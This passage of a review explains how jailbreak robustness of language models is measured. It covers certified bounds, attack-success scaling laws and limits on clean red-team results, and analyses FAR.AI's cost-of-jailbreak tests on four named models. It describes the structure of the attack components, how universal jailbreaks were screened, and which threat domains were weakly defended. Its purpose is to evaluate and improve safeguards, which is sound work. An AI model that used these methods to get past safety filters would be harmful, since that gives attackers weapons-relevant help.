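Suppose an attacker changes $d$ tokens to lower the score. In a fraction $\beta^d$ of the copies, the system happens to hide all $d$ changed tokens. Those copies are identical to copies of the original request, so the changes can't affect their scores.

To turn this into a guarantee, the researchers use a version of the knapsack problem, a puzzle about packing items that each have a weight and a value. Each possible copy is an item. Its weight is the probability that the original request produces it, and its value is the probability that the attacked request produces it. The researchers measure the detector's average score on the original request, $p_A$, and assume nothing else about the detector. They look for the copies the detector could be flagging that have a total weight of $p_A$ and the lowest possible total value. That total value is the lowest average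 score the attacked request could get.

The solution is to pack the items with the least value per unit of weight first. A copy of the original in which any of the $d$ tokens is still visible has no value at all, because the attacked request has a different token in that position and can't produce it. These copies have a total weight of $1-\beta^d$. Once they run out, the only copies left are those with all $d$ positions hidden, and their weight equals their value. Hence

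$$g(x_{\text{adv}}) \ge p_A - (1 - \beta^d).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and a detector's average score on the original request is 0.995. If the attacker changes two tokens, the score stays at or above $0.995 - 0.99 = 0.005$. If the attacker changes three, the lower bound is $0.995 - 0.999$, which is below zero and guarantees nothing. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which the bound stays at or above the threshold. Here it is two, provided the threshold is no higher than 0.005.

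### How much of the attacker's freedom the guarantee covers

The best average radius for changes anywhere in a request was 2.02 tokens, from a GPT-4o-based detector using a variant that replaces tokens at random instead of hiding them. There was little room to do better on these short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that changing about three well-chosen tokens would remove the harmful meaning, and a detector need not flag a request that is no longer harmful.

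That also shows why the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of what an attacker can do. Changing two tokens can make a harmful request harmless, while translating the request or framing it as role-play can change nearly every token and keep its purpose intact. The guarantee doesn't cover these larger rewrites, which include most of the jailbreaks people use.

In another setting, the researchers fixed the first ten tokens of the request and let the attacker change only the rest of it and padding added at the end. A detector based on Llama 3 8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens. This radius counts substitutions within the part the attacker could change, so it doesn't mean that the detector can withstand any six appended tokens.

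The guarantee also depends on an extremely low threshold, $\tau = 0.000046$, at which one copy in about 22,000 with the maximum harm score is enough to block a request. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius fell to zero. For the hiding method, this follows from the formula. With $\beta = 0.1$, the system hides a single changed token in only 10% of copies, so the bound can't be higher than 0.1. A very low threshold could block many harmless requests. The researchers chose theirs by testing harmless prompts, but they did not estimate the false alarm rate on a separate set. Measuring such a small average would also take tens of thousands of copies per request, which is a lot of computation for a filter that checks every message.

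### Equal averages with different risks

Since guarantees cover so little, testers mostly have to estimate the effect of many attempts from the results of fewer. An average success rate isn't enough to do this. Suppose a test has 100 goals, each with a 1% chance of success per attempt. An attacker who makes 100 attempts at each goal can expect to achieve $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of them. If instead every attempt at one goal succeeds and every attempt at the other 99 fails, the attacker achieves 1% of the goals, however many attempts they make. Both tests have an expected success rate of 1% for a single attempt, which is one reason a rate based on one response can't be compared with one based on 392.

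The table gives the expected share of goals that the attacker has *not* achieved, and adds a third case in which the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 2%.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 2% | 99% | 43% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100% for one goal in 100, 0 for the rest | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

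In the first row, the share shrinks exponentially, by the same proportion with every extra attempt. In the second, it eventually shrinks polynomially: ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many goals. The average of $(1-p)^k$ over chances between 0 and 0.02 is

$$\frac{1}{0.02}\int_0^{0.02} (1-p)^k\,dp \approx \frac{50}{k}$$

for large $k$. Each goal in this row still has a failure rate that falls exponentially. The average falls more slowly because the easy goals soon drop out, leaving goals with chances closer and closer to zero.

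Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general version. If the density of goals whose chance of success $p$ is near 0 is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, the share still unachieved after $k$ attempts falls in proportion to $k^{-b}$. Under mild conditions the reverse is also true, so a power-law curve implies a tail of very hard goals. They checked this on data from an attack that makes many random alterations to each of 159 HarmBench requests. For most of the models, the average failure rate followed a power law, even though the failure rate on each request fell exponentially. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which the attack broke on every request within the budget. It had no tail of very hard goals, so its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

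### When growth is polynomial and when it is exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, combine the two patterns in one formula. Let $P$ be the probability that a single response to a goal is safe, and let $e^{-\mu}$ be the highest value that $P$ approaches for any goal. After many attempts,

$$1 - \mathrm{ASR}_k \approx C\,k^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu k},$$

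where $\nu$ depends on how many goals are close to that highest value and $C$ is a constant. If the safest goals are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is zero and the growth is polynomial, as in the second row of the table. If even the safest goal has some minimum chance of failure, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential term eventually takes over, as in the first row.

In experiments on Llama and OLMo models, the success rate of plain harmful requests grew polynomially with the number of attempts. Adding adversarial text could make the growth exponential, depending on how strong the attack was compared with the model's safety training. Under attack, growth stayed roughly polynomial for a strong OpenAI model but departed substantially from that pattern for Llama 3.2 3B. If this is right, an attack that leaves no harmful goals the model almost always refuses is much more dangerous than its success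 rate after a few attempts would suggest.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a less alarming explanation. Any real test has a limited list of goals, and after enough attempts the hardest one accounts for nearly all the remaining failures. The average then becomes exponential, even if the wider population of harmful requests would have given a different curve. Biroli made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 goals against small Qwen models and then compared random subsets of the goals. The exponential phase began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

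This is good evidence that a short list of goals can produce the effect, but it doesn't show that the list produced it in Halder and colleagues' experiments. Biroli's main attack adds random noise to the model's input, whereas theirs adds text optimised by a search. A strong enough attack could still leave every goal with a minimum chance of failure.

Biroli also disputes that the polynomial phase has a fixed exponent. In the Qwen data, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Doubling the number of attempts removes about 7% of the remaining goals when the exponent is 0.1, and 75% when it is 2. A tester who fitted a power law to the first few attempts would badly underestimate a persistent attacker.

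### What a clean result proves

Often a test finds no successes at all, which leaves no curve to fit. For $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success $p$ is the value that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to red-teaming. If none of 520 prompts produces harm, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is 0.57%, and with 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take almost 30,000 trials without a harmful response.

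The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the ones in the test. FAR.AI uses the rule in its dollar estimates. If all 1,000 of its random combinations of attack components failed on some goal, the 95% limit on the share of combinations that work would be 0.3%. There are more than a hundred million possible combinations, so 300,000 could still work, and an attacker needs only one and doesn't have to search at random. Kaur makes the general point that harm could be concentrated in a region that the test almost never samples but that users or attackers reach nearly every time. Without some assumption that links the test to deployment, a test with no failures sets no limit on harm in deployment.

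The attempts also have to be independent, and benchmark prompts often come from a small number of templates. If related prompts come in groups of $m$ and the results within a group have correlation $\rho$, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the limit roughly doubles to 1.1%. An adaptive attack is a more extreme case. If an expert sends 100 messages, basing each on the last reply, Kaur counts this as one trial, and the 95% upper limit after one failed trial is 95%. To lower that limit, testers have to repeat the whole attack from scratch with different people. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a model's responses to a repeated prompt aren't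 always independent, and that ten responses per prompt will almost never reveal a failure with a probability of one in a million.

A clean result is more convincing if the same procedure would probably have broken an unsafe model. Kaur compares two hypothetical procedures. The first breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so when it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The second also breaks 90% of unsafe models, but it breaks 85% of acceptable ones, so its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To tell such procedures apart, testers need to run them on both a model they already know to be unsafe and an acceptable one. Developers rarely report these results.

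Testers can sometimes prove that a single prompt carries a risk even when ordinary sampling produces no failures. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat a model's possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. They steer a search towards branches that are likely to be harmful, calculate the exact probability of each harmful answer found, and add these probabilities up. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so it is a lower bound on the risk, provided the judge's labels are correct. In one of their examples, ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7 found no harmful answers, so it could not give a lower bound above zero. The method needs the model's token probabilities, and a low total may only mean that the search missed harmful answers.

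### Predicting a long attack from a short one

Testers who can run only 100 attempts per goal may want to estimate the results of 1,000. The simplest method is to take each goal's observed success rate and assume it stays the same. This gives a goal with no successes an estimated rate of zero, although by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3%.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the pattern of successes across all the goals to estimate how many have chances too small to measure. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts. If $\alpha$ is the fitted exponent near zero, the prediction for $N$ attempts from a test of $n$ is

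$$1 - \mathrm{ASR}_N \approx (1 - \mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For instance, if 40% of goals remain after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.5, about $0.4 \times \sqrt{0.1} \approx 13\%$ should remain after 1,000.

Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the new method's predictions for 1,000 attempts were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters the letters of a request had an actual success rate of 92.6% according to one judge. The new method predicted 89.4% and the simple one 77.2%. Ranking attacks by a single attempt would have placed this one below another that adds machine-written text, although it was ahead by the 15th attempt and led by 17 percentage points after 1,000.

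Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, and the largest error was 6 points. Predicting too low is the worse error in a safety test, and Biroli's rising exponent would produce it. Biroli tried a harder prediction, from 100 attempts to 10,000, on two Qwen models. Feng and colleagues' distribution typically mispredicted the share of unachieved goals by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 2 on the other. Biroli's own five-parameter model was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both. A plain power law did worst, with errors of up to a factor of 20 under one way of labelling the responses.

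A model can forecast a judge's verdicts accurately without forecasting harm accurately. One of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% of responses, and another flagged 0.3% of the same responses. In a blind check by hand, 14% of the responses flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. Biroli's model fitted both sets of verdicts well, so its fit doesn't show which set is the better measure of harm.

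The choice of curve is also unsettled. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits success against the attacker's computing power with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. Different types of curve can look alike over the range researchers test but diverge beyond it. Predicting success for ten times as many attempts seems reasonably safe if the attack, goals and judge stay the same. A new attack or an updated safeguard changes the chance of success on each attempt, and none of these formulas covers an adaptive attack.

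*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) similarly tries to predict how risks grow in ordinary use as a model handles more queries. The method assumes that past queries are representative of future ones. This assumption is plausible for many everyday failures, but less so for jailbreaks, because attackers change their queries when the old ones stop working.

### Predicting what stronger or weaker attackers can do

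*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) extrapolates from one attacker to another. The study covers more than 500 pairs of language models in which one tries to jailbreak the other using methods that imitate human red-teamers. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For each target, the results follow an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

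$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\delta + b)}},$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's capability minus the target's, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, for example, an attacker equal to its target succeeds half of the time, and one that is two units behind succeeds 12% of the time.

According to the study, this capability-gap law implies that human red-teamers, whose ability is roughly fixed, may become ineffective against future models, and that models already in use will become easier to break as better attacking models appear. The second problem is a particular concern for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

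The second conclusion needs less extrapolation because it concerns targets that researchers can already test. The forecast about people is less certain. Four Llama models didn't fit the general pattern, so a target's capability alone doesn't determine its resistance. As with model size, newer models' better safety training could account for part of the trend. Stronger attack methods also shifted the curve. In the example above, a method that raised $b$ by 2 would bring the weaker attacker back from 12% to 50% without making it any more capable. People can adopt new methods and use AI models to help them.

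So far, people can still jailbreak models. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, 18 months after the forecast, participants broke even the most resistant model, though they may have had help from AI tools. Suppose that model's failure rate of 0.3% per attempt held for an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at each goal. The attacker could expect to achieve 95% of the goals if every goal had the same chance of success, but only 0.3% if attempts always succeeded on a few goals and never on the rest.

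## The cost of breaking deployed models in the FAR.AI tests

An attacker choosing between deployed models may care more about the cost of finding a technique that works reliably than about the chance that one attempt succeeds. FAR.AI estimated that cost in July 2026 for the launch of its AI Security Leaderboard. Its team attacked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The team used the developers' own APIs, so the results cover filters and other defences outside the model as well as refusal training.

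### Building and screening the attacks

Timm and colleagues sort their 67 attack components by role. The 23 core strategies each carry the harmful request, 21 components strengthen an attack without carrying the request, 17 change the form of the content, and 6 are follow-up messages sent after the model's first reply. Every attack has one core strategy, any number of strengthening components, at most one change of form, and an optional follow-up. The team allows only one change of form because models often can't interpret text that has been changed twice.

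Most of the components come from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The team usually adapted them because developers tend to block widely circulated prompts. The test is therefore better at showing whether a developer has dealt with a general weakness than whether it has blocked one famous prompt.

In the random search, a program divided 1,000 attacks evenly among the core strategies and picked the other components at random. In the expert search, one red-teamer also had to divide 500 attacks evenly among the core strategies, but could choose the other components from experience. Neither set of attacks targeted a particular model or domain.

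The 360 attack goals cover five kinds of threat, with 72 goals for each. Half of the goals involve technical information that is itself harmful, and the other half are less technical and make a harmful purpose clear.

Trying every attack on every goal would have taken 540,000 responses per model. The team instead screened the attacks in three stages and decided separately for each model and domain which attacks advanced.

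| Stage | Goals per domain | Share of goals an attack must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

An attack that passes the last stage counts as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain. The screening wrongly rejects few such attacks. If successes are independent, an attack that works on exactly 75% of goals has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

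### What the two searches found

The table counts each attack once if it is universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random search: universal jailbreaks | Share of 1,000 | Expert search: universal jailbreaks | Share of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 6.3% | 385 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.8% | 231 | 46.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

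The expert's list was half as long as the random one, so the totals understate the value of expertise. The expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal for Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone with this red-teamer's knowledge could probably jailbreak Grok 4.5 with any one attack from the list. The expert's universal jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the random ones worked in only one.

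Chance in the random draw can't explain the difference between the two weaker models. The 95% intervals are about 50 to 80 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 attacks for Grok 4.5 and about 11 to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Neither search found a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, though the expert's list had included ten for Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, so its developer seems to have strengthened its defenses only in biology.

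Biology was also better defended against requests without any jailbreak. Gemini's outer defences blocked at least 97% of plain requests about biology before the model produced anything, but almost none in the other domains. Grok's defences blocked more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and less than 10% elsewhere. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, gave two reasons in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The first is that developers started with biology, and strong safeguards take about a year of work. The second is that dangerous questions are easier to identify in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge concerns manufacturing and has ordinary industrial uses.

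The two strongest models reached the same score in different ways. Claude Fable 5's outer defences blocked every plain request in every domain. GPT-5.6 Sol's outer defences blocked most plain requests about biology and cyber threats but at most 20% of those in the other domains, so its resistance in chemistry and explosives must depend more on the model's own refusals or on checks of its answers.

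Timm and colleagues also tried each goal ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of the 180 technical goals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro for one each, and Claude Fable 5 for none. No model answered any of the 180 goals whose purpose was plainly harmful. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that with a jailbreak, the openly harmful requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones. Developers may see little point in hardening models against openly stated intent, since an attacker can rephrase the request, but Gleave suggested that this hardening could also be an easy improvement they have missed.

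### Which components help

To find out what each component contributes, Timm and colleagues calculate its marginal lift. For a component $c$, this is

$$\text{lift}(c) = \text{average success rate with } c - \text{average success rate without } c.$$

If attacks that contain a component succeed 9% of the time and attacks without it succeed 6% of the time, the component's lift is 3 percentage points. The team calculated lift from only the random attacks, because the program had picked their components independently. An expert tends to use good components together, which makes it hard to tell which of them made an attack succeed.

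The lifts support the red-teamer's choices. The five components that the red-teamer favoured most relative to the random search all had positive lifts, and five that the red-teamer never used had lifts close to zero or below. Some components helped against both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped in some cases and had little or negative effect in others.

Lift is an average over many combinations, so it can hide a useful pairing. A component that adds 20 points with half of the core strategies and subtracts 20 with the other half would have a lift of zero, but it would still help an attacker who knew which strategies to pair it with. Pairings matter because, according to Gleave, most of the techniques don't work on their own. The experiment that repeated a small model's training suggests that an attack's general strength carries over to other models better than its success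 on a particular request does. So a list of lifts is probably more useful for choosing what to test on the next model than a list of the exact attacks that worked on this one.

To check whether the two searches found the same weak points, the team also ranked the ten combinations of a weaker model and a domain twice, once by the average success rate of the random attacks and once by that of the expert's attacks. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means an identical order, so a combination that was weak against random attacks was almost always weak against the expert's too. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert sharpened attacks on existing weak points and didn't find different kinds of weakness.

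This is useful for a developer without an expert, since a cheap random search can show which domain needs work. The stronger conclusion, that the expert found no new kind of weakness, is less well supported. Both searches used the same 67 components and the same even spread of core strategies, so the expert had little opportunity to find anything different. A correlation between domain averages also can't show whether two attacks get past the same safeguard. For the two strongest models, there were no successes, so the random search can't show where an expert might succeed.

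### The judge's mistakes

The judge in these tests is GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. To check it, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. The judge's labels matched theirs on 89.0% of them. It counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

| Domain | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0% | 33.3% |
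| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% |
| Cyber | 0% | 11.4% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% |

These rates reflect a second round of labelling. At first, the judge and the labellers disagreed on 84 responses, and the false negative rate was 28.5%. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the judge on 18. They did not recheck the responses where the judge and the labellers had agreed, so the second round could only make the judge look more accurate.

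Missing a quarter of successes has a large effect when an attack has to reach a fixed threshold. If an attack truly works on a share $a$ of goals, the judge will on average record a rate of

$$0.023 + (0.764 - 0.023)\,a,$$

where 0.764 is the share of real successes that it recognises. For the recorded rate to reach 0.75, $a$ has to be about 0.98. Taken literally, an attack would have to work on almost every goal before the judge counted it as universal. That is probably too pessimistic, because a strong attack may produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise. More than three quarters of the expert's attacks passed the threshold on Grok 4.5, and it is hard to believe that they all worked 98% of the time. But the true number of universal jailbreaks is very likely higher than the published one.

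The judge's errors are most worrying in biology, where it missed a third of real successes and had no false positives. At that miss rate, even an attack that worked on every goal would average a recorded success rate of only 67%, which is below the threshold. The judge's errors could therefore partly explain the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology. They can't fully explain it, because ten attacks did pass the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, and the high share of blocked requests is separate evidence that biology has better protection. The miss rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 23% to 46% based on 60 real successes.

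The labelled responses came from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Only Gemini was among the four models in the final comparison. The final labels include no real successes from the Claude or GPT model, so the judge's miss rate on those developers' models is unknown. Timm and colleagues argue that differences in error rates don't affect the comparison between models. The similar miss rates for Grok (23.0%) and Gemini (24.7%) support this. For the two models at the top of the leaderboard, it is an assumption, though a reasonable one, because the judge would have to miss a great many successes to report no universal jailbreaks when there were hundreds.

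### From responses to dollars

Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who works through a pool of candidate attacks in random order. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 goals and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. A candidate that survives gets a full test of 103 responses, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

$$\text{Cost} = \underbrace{\bar c}_{\substack{\text{price per}\\ \text{response}}} \times \underbrace{\big[\,8 + \bar s\,(103 - 8)\,\big]}_{\substack{\text{responses per}\\ \text{candidate}}} \times \underbrace{\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}}_{\substack{\text{candidates}\\ \text{tried}}} \times \underbrace{D}_{\substack{\text{correction for}\\ \text{near-duplicates}}}.$$

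Here $\bar c$ is the average price of the words the model reads and writes, $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate gets through the first 8 goals, and $|V|$ is the number of candidates. The weight $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests, so the weights sum to the expected number of usable jailbreaks in the pool.

A standard calculation gives 103 as the smallest test size at which an attack with a true success rate of 75% would wrongly pass no more than 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 85% would pass at least 80% of the time. Since each domain has only 72 goals, the cost formula assumes a longer final test than the one FAR.AI ran.

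Before calculating the weights, the team marks down attacks that were only moderately successful in its own tests. It treats a measured success rate of 50% or less as zero and one above 90% as 100%, with a sliding scale in between. After this adjustment, an attack measured at exactly 75% has a little over a one in three chance of passing the full test, while one measured at 80% has a 97% chance.

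The correction for near-duplicates compares the components of every pair of attacks. The similarity $\rho_{uv}$ between attacks $u$ and $v$ is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any that every attack has in common. Two attacks with four components each, two of them shared, have a similarity of $2/6 \approx 0.33$. The correction is

$$D = \frac{\sum_{u,v} w_u w_v\,\rho_{uv}}{\sum_v w_v^2}.$$

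For $n$ equally good attacks that all have the same similarity $\rho$ to one another, $D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$. Ten attacks with nothing in common ($\rho = 0$) give $D = 1$ and count as ten, while ten copies of one idea ($\rho = 1$) give $D = 10$ and count as one.

In an invented example, a response costs 5 cents and the pool has 1,000 candidates, of which 20 always pass and the rest never do. If 4% of candidates get through the first 8 goals, the attacker needs an average of $8 + 0.04 \times 95 = 11.8$ responses per candidate. The attacker tries about 50 candidates, which takes 590 responses and costs \$29.50. If each pair of the 20 good attacks has a similarity of 0.2, then $D = 1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$, and the cost rises by that factor to about \$142.

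The correction doesn't fit the attacker it is meant to describe. Someone who draws candidates in random order will find one of 20 good attacks just as soon whether or not the 20 are alike, so they would pay \$29.50 either way. $D$ reflects how easily a developer could repair the damage, because one fix might stop ten copies of the same idea but not ten different ideas. That is worth measuring separately from the price of finding a first jailbreak.

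### Why the same model has two prices

FAR.AI's headline figures, \$58 for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are simple averages of the amount spent on the random search per universal jailbreak found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives total spending of about \$3,700 on Grok 4.5 and \$5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages don't come from the formula, which estimates the cost of a *first* jailbreak in one domain and includes a longer final test, the markdown for moderate success and the correction for near-duplicates.

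| Model | Attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Screens first | \$102 | over \$14,200 | \$136 | \$164 | \$206 |
| Grok 4.5 | Full test every time | \$719 | over \$14,200 | \$838 | \$925 | \$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Screens first | \$307 | over \$14,200 | \$393 | \$316 | \$581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full test every time | \$3,300 | over \$14,200 | \$2,800 | \$1,900 | \$6,200 |
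| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Either | over \$14,200 | over \$14,200 | over \$14,200 | over \$14,200 | over \$14,200 |

For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the formula gives \$206, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost at \$24. The \$24 is another simple average, but for one domain. It can be lower than the overall \$58 because an attack that works in three domains counts three times across the domain averages but only once in the overall average. If a fifth of the spending on Grok 4.5 went to the cyber domain, \$24 per jailbreak would mean that about 30 of the 63 universal jailbreaks worked there.

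The announcement also overstates what the \$58 buys by describing an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The technical report contains no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and an attack needs to work in only one domain to be included in the average. Gleave recalled that no single attack covered more than four domains.

### What "more than \$14,200" means

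If nothing in the pool works, the sum of the weights is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then sets the sum to 3, which by the rule of three is the largest expected number of successes consistent with observing none, at 95% confidence. If a universal jailbreak exists, FAR.AI is then 95% confident that finding it this way would cost at least the resulting amount.

Every cell without a successful jailbreak has the same minimum cost, including the biology cells for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The printed formula doesn't explain this, because its first term is the price of a response, which differs between models.

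The size of the minimum is also puzzling. With 1,000 candidates and 3 expected successes, an attacker would try about 334 candidates before finding one that works. Nearly all would fail after 8 responses, so the search would take roughly 2,700 responses. FAR.AI's first stage used 40,000 responses from each model for the random attacks alone. The total cost for Grok 4.5 was about \$3,700, so each response cost at most about 9 cents. At that price, the formula gives a minimum of about \$240 for Grok 4.5 in biology.

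The published minimum fits an attacker who never screens candidates. Running the full test on 334 candidates takes about 34,000 responses, which would cost \$14,200 at 41 cents each. FAR.AI estimates the same minimum for attackers who screen and those who don't, even though screening cuts the cost of a chemical jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro from \$3,300 to \$307. Timm and colleagues don't explain why.

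This weakens the claim that the cost of breaking a model varies by more than a hundredfold. The \$58 figure is a simple average for a search with screening, while the \$14,200 figure is a minimum that seems to assume no screening. If an attacker runs the full test every time, breaking Grok 4.5 costs \$719 to \$954 in the four domains where it broke, so the \$14,200 minimum is 15 to 20 times as high. The jailbreak counts, which don't depend on prices, support a gap of about the same size. Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5, and at 95% confidence they make up no more than 0.3% for each of the two strongest models. The real gap could be far wider, because nobody knows whether the pool contains any universal jailbreak for those models.

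The order of the models is much more reliable than the dollar amounts. When the team varied the settings of its formula one at a time, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing only the screening rules moved the typical cost between \$120 and \$925 for Grok 4.5, and between \$285 and \$3,300 for Gemini. Oddly, the estimated cost fell when the team raised the share of goals that a universal jailbreak must achieve. Testing whether an attack clears a 60% threshold takes 142 responses, but a 90% threshold takes only 25, and this saving outweighed the smaller number of attacks that passed. This does not mean that a more reliable jailbreak is cheaper to find.

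### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet version 1.0, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds reliably gets usable help with any of the five threats. FAR.AI says meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure. Failing it means the model has weaknesses that other developers have already dealt with in their own products.

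The test is much better at identifying failures than at confirming passes. The judge mistakes too few failed attacks for successes to lift a weak attack over the 75% threshold, so Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly fail. A pass could result from a missed success, the choice of components, or the threshold itself. Under that threshold, a model with a hundred attacks that each work on 70% of goals would have no universal jailbreaks. Gleave also accepts that the field may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks, since a narrow one that supplies the crucial step of a plan could do great harm.

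For developers who fall short, Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal states, filtering requests and answers independently, and training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's. They also advise testing combinations of attacks, not just single ones. Gleave's first choice is a monitor that reads the reasoning, because even a jailbroken model usually writes out its plan there.

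FAR.AI argues that all the weaknesses it found are fixable, since the necessary defences are public and already in use. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence for this, but the leaderboard contains no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how those defences affect ordinary users. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution about asking Fable 5 how sake is fermented. The system treated this as a biology question and passed it to an older model. Gleave thinks such wide safety margins can't work for cyber threats, because writing malicious software is too similar to ordinary programming, which brings in much of the model developers' revenue.

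### Attackers the prices leave out

All the attacks were static. Timm and colleagues note that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, while adaptive attacks can be especially effective against them. The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore provide the least evidence about how these models would hold up against adaptive attackers, who are the most likely to break them.

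The expert search also depends on one person. Another red-teamer might have chosen better or worse components, and with a single list we can't tell how much of the result is due to this expert's choices. The expert would probably have found more without the rules, which required equal use of every core strategy, including ones the expert may have thought poor, and didn't allow tailoring to a model or domain.

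Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The labellers were red-teamers, not weapons specialists, and they judged only whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess. A jailbroken model might comply and still get the details wrong. Gleave described an experiment at ETH Zurich in which models trained to refuse mathematics questions lost up to 92% of their accuracy when jailbroken. He also described more recent work at Anthropic that found almost no loss in its newest models. The loss would have to be enormous and vary widely between models to change the ranking. It matters more for interpreting the prices, since a \$58 jailbreak could produce confident but useless instructions.

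The prices also cover only what the target's developer charges, and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools: the 67 components, the program that combines them, and a judge with a marking scheme for every goal. A novice without a judge would have to decide which of several hundred answers about explosives were good, which a novice can't do. The formula also assumes that nobody interrupts the search. At 9 cents or less per response, \$102 pays for more than 1,100 harmful requests, and a developer could well notice these and close the account.

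Other assumptions overstate the price for some attackers. An attacker who needs one answer doesn't need a technique that works on 75% of a domain, and can skip the long reliability test. FAR.AI's headline prices are also for random search, although searching the expert's list would have been far cheaper. Timm and colleagues accept that the figures are useful for comparing models but are not what a real attacker would pay.

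### Newer models and developers' responses

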